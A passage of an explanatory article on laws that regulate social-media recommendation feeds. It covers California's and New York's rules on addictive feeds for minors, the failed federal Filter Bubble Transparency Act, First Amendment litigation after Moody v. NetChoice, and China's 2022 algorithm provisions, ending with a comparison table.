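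California's law phases in its age checks. Until the end of 2026, the ban on addictive feeds applies only where a platform actually knows that a user is a minor. From 1 January 2027, the platform must have reasonably determined that the user is an adult. That date is also the deadline for detailed regulations on age checks and consent, according to the California Attorney General's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)*. SB 976 also sets a one-hour daily limit on addictive feeds, which parents can change. This is the provision in the two laws closest to the self-set limits that reduced use in the trial by Allcott and colleagues, though a limit chosen by a parent or legislature may work differently from one people choose for themselves.

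The experiments on chronological feeds studied adults, so their results may not hold for teenagers. There is reason to expect a larger effect, because some participants in the Meta study moved to TikTok and YouTube, whereas these laws apply to all the big platforms at once. A 13-year-old who joins Instagram under the new rules will also choose whom to follow without having seen years of personalised recommendations. However, she may ask her parents for permission to use the personalised feed, and nobody knows how many parents will agree.

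Only the Attorney General can enforce New York's law, and enforcement suits cannot begin until late July 2027, 180 days after the law takes effect. Civil penalties are up to $5,000 per violation. If a court counted each affected minor as one violation, a platform with 100,000 affected minors could owe up to $500 million.

### The federal bill for everyone

Congress has considered a bill much closer to the EU's law. Senator John Thune introduced the Filter Bubble Transparency Act in 2019 and again in 2021. It would have required large platforms to tell users when a ranking relied on personal data they had not expressly provided for that purpose, and to let them switch easily to a version that did not use such data. That version could still have used search terms, followed accounts and saved preferences, such as a teenager's request to see more drawing.

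The bill would have given every user, including adults, the same switch, so it needed no age check. The personalised feed would have remained the default. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 to pass a children's online safety bill that included the text, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

### The free-speech objection

Technology companies argue that the state laws violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. Their argument has three steps.

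The US legal argument begins with the idea that choosing and arranging other people's speech is itself speech. In 1974 the Supreme Court held that Florida could not force a newspaper to print replies from politicians the paper had criticised, because deciding what to print is a matter of editorial judgement.

The companies then argue that a feed is a compilation of this kind. They rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms could remove or demote posts. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform such as Facebook makes expressive choices when it applies its own content standards to its main feed, and that a state may not override those choices to get a balance of views it prefers.

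Finally, the companies say that requiring a parent's permission for such a feed burdens both the platform's speech and the minor's access to it. The *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2025) from NetChoice, a trade group that represents Google, Meta, X and others, cites two Supreme Court decisions in support. One struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, and the other a state law that kept convicted sex offenders off social media. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that often criticizes the companies, supports their position here. Mackey (2026), in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, argues for the group that teenagers have their own right to receive recommended posts from other users. The requirement would also make it harder for teenagers who post, such as a 16-year-old musician with 30 followers,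 to reach other teenagers.

If all three steps hold, a state must justify its law under heightened scrutiny. A law that singles out speech for its content faces a test so strict that few laws survive it. For other laws, the state must show that the law serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

### What *Moody* left open

*Moody* did not finally decide whether the Florida and Texas laws were valid. To have a law struck down as a whole, a challenger must show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. The Court sent both cases back because nobody had made that comparison and the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered.

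In a footnote, the majority also said it was not addressing feeds "whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online" and give people what they appear to want without regard to any content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote in a separate opinion that the First Amendment might apply differently to an algorithm that merely shows each user what it predicts they will like.

Few feeds respond "solely" to behaviour. X's system predicts Ana's reactions from her history, much like the algorithm in the footnote. But people at X chose how to weight those predictions, and the system also filters out spam and violent material. Facebook's ranking in 2020 applied a content standard by demoting sources that repeatedly shared misinformation. So a court has to decide whether some editorial judgement makes the whole feed expressive, or whether a state may regulate the behavioural part separately.

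### How later courts have applied it

The first notable ruling used *Moody* against a platform. In August 2024 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia let a mother sue TikTok over videos its algorithm had recommended to her ten-year-old daughter, who died attempting a "blackout challenge". The judges reasoned that Section 230 shields a platform from liability only for other people's speech, so it does not cover the platform's recommendations if those are its own speech. Companies that successfully argue that their recommendations are protected speech may therefore lose some of their protection under Section 230.

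District Judge Edward Davila mostly declined to block California's law in December 2024. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, largely upheld that decision on 9 September 2025 in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025). Writing for a three-judge panel, Nelson held that whether a feed is expressive depends heavily on the facts, according to The Star's *California limits on 'addictive' social media feeds for children largely upheld* (2025), and that NetChoice had not shown that the law's alleged unconstitutional applications predominated. Because the question depends on the facts, a court would need to look at each member's algorithm, so NetChoice could not sue over the feed rules on its members' behalf, as Crowell & Moring's *NetChoice LLC v. Bonta* explains. The panel did block one provision, a restriction on showing minors the number of likes.

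PPC Land's *Google and Meta sue California over social media age restrictions law* reports that Google and Meta then filed their own separate complaints on 13 November 2025, based on their editorial rights, and that TikTok also sued. In August 2026 Judge Davila refused to block the law. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, he considered a personalised feed for minors a "mirror" of the user's own interests and not protected speech.

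Ranking depends on the company's choices as well as the user's behaviour, so a mirror is a poor metaphor for it. When X reduces the weight it gives to replies, a user's feed changes even if the user has not. Milli and colleagues also found, with political tweets, that a feed can reflect people's reactions without reflecting their interests. These facts could help companies in court, because they are evidence that someone's judgement shapes the feed. But to use them, a company would have to stress how much it influences what teenagers see, which is awkward when it tells everyone else that it only gives people what they want.

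Google and Meta asked the appeals court to block enforcement, and in September California asked the court to reject their request, according to MediaPost's *California Battles Google, Meta Over Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026). No decision has emerged since. Also in September, California enacted another law that bars platforms from offering teenagers personalised accounts with addictive features, according to Law360's *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids*.

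NetChoice sued on 23 November 2026, asking a federal court in Manhattan to stop New York's rules before January (*NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules*, 2026). It argues that the state is interfering with how platforms arrange speech and that age checks burden adults. The second argument has been harder to win since the Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornographic websites in 2025. In *netchoice*, a series of posts on the blog Techdirt, Masnick and Gellis criticise a June 2026 appeals ruling that favoured Ohio's restrictions on minors' use of social media. They fear that courts are extending the reasoning used for pornographic websites to ordinary speech.

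### The states' reply

The states answer that they regulate how a platform builds a feed, not the content in it. The California Attorney General points out that young users can still search for anything, follow or block any source, and see posts in time order. New York's statute lets platforms remove material they consider objectionable. The laws don't make any post unavailable, and they apply equally to a video about algebra and one about dieting.

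*Amicus Brief NetChoice v Bonta SB 976* (2025), from EPIC, a privacy organisation that supported California, adds that *Moody* protects content moderation decisions, but that generating a feed from surveillance data expresses nothing. On this view, X can express disapproval of violent videos by demoting them for everybody, but it conveys no opinion about fights when it predicts that one boy will watch a fight to the end.

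NetChoice could reply that a librarian who recommends books based on what a child has borrowed is exercising judgement, and that a law against looking at those records would make the recommendations worse. The analogy has some force, but the librarian has an opinion about the books, whereas a ranking model may have been trained only to predict what the child will do next. The states' position seems strong for a feed built purely on predicted engagement and weaker for one that uses personal data for a real editorial aim, such as matching beginners with simpler science videos. Both laws treat these two kinds of feed alike, which makes them easier to enforce but leaves room for narrower challenges by particular companies.

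### China's 2022 provisions

China's provisions on algorithmic recommendation came into force on 1 March 2022, before the EU adopted the Digital Services Act. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and oversees online censorship, issued them jointly with three other agencies. They apply to shopping and delivery apps as well as social media.

Article 16 requires providers to tell users clearly that they use algorithmic recommendation and to publish its basic principles, purpose and main mechanisms. As in the EU, they do not have to disclose weights. Providers whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise people must also file details with the regulator within ten working days of launch, including the type of algorithm and a safety self-assessment. The regulator may see far more than it publishes, which is a short summary describing roughly what each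 algorithm is for. Its first list, in August 2022, covered 30 algorithms.

Article 17 requires providers to offer users either an option not based on their personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. The provider chooses which to offer, but if a user switches recommendations off, it must stop them immediately. It must also let users select or delete the tags it uses to describe their personal characteristics. Instagram introduced a similar control, an editable list of topics, nearly four years later, though no law required it to.

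Another article prohibits algorithms that induce users to become addicted or spend excessively. Fines for breaking the main duties range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), but the regulator can also order a service to stop updating its content, which is a more serious threat to a large company.

In November 2024 China's regulator began a campaign of almost three months against "information cocoons", feeds that keep showing a person more of the same. It told platforms to vary their recommendations, provide proper "not interested" functions, and stop forcing users to choose interest tags. In 2025 Douyin, TikTok's sister app in China, published explanations of its ranking. The concern resembles the Commission's "rabbit hole" finding against TikTok. The 2022 provisions already encouraged platforms to break up runs of similar items, but the Commission considers this kind of "dispersion"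 inadequate at TikTok. Making it a duty may therefore not achieve much unless someone tests the result.

The best evidence on the effects of such an opt-out comes from online shopping. For *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2024), Sun, Yuan and colleagues removed personal data from the homepage recommendations of 555,800 randomly chosen customers of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Recommendations narrowed to fewer products, clicks and purchases fell sharply, and sellers of niche goods lost the most. This supports the suspicion that a feed without profiling favours whatever is already popular. However, because the experiment imposed the change on customers, it cannot show how many people would find the opt-out setting or keep personalisation off. Nor does a fall in purchases show that an opt-out would reduce unwanted scrolling.

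China's experience is hard to apply elsewhere because the same provisions control content. They require providers to promote "mainstream values" and to place approved material prominently, such as on the first screen and in lists of trending topics. A user who deletes every tag and switches off personalisation still gets those items. If a feed becomes more varied, outside researchers have little means of telling whether it shows a wider range of what people post or more of the approved material. In the United States, a rule about prominent placement would almost certainly violate the First Amendment. The switch and the editable tags could work without such a rule, but China has never tried them that way.

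| | Who is covered | Default | What platforms must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | All users of very large online platforms, for the non-profiled option | Profiled feed until the user switches | Main parameters and the reasons for their importance, including on most smaller platforms |
| New York and California | Minors, with age checks for adults | No addictive feed until a parent consents | No ranking criteria; in New York, parents must learn that the service works without the addictive feed |
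| China | Users of almost any recommendation service | Personalised feed until the user switches | Basic principles, purpose and main mechanisms to the public, with more detail to the regulator |
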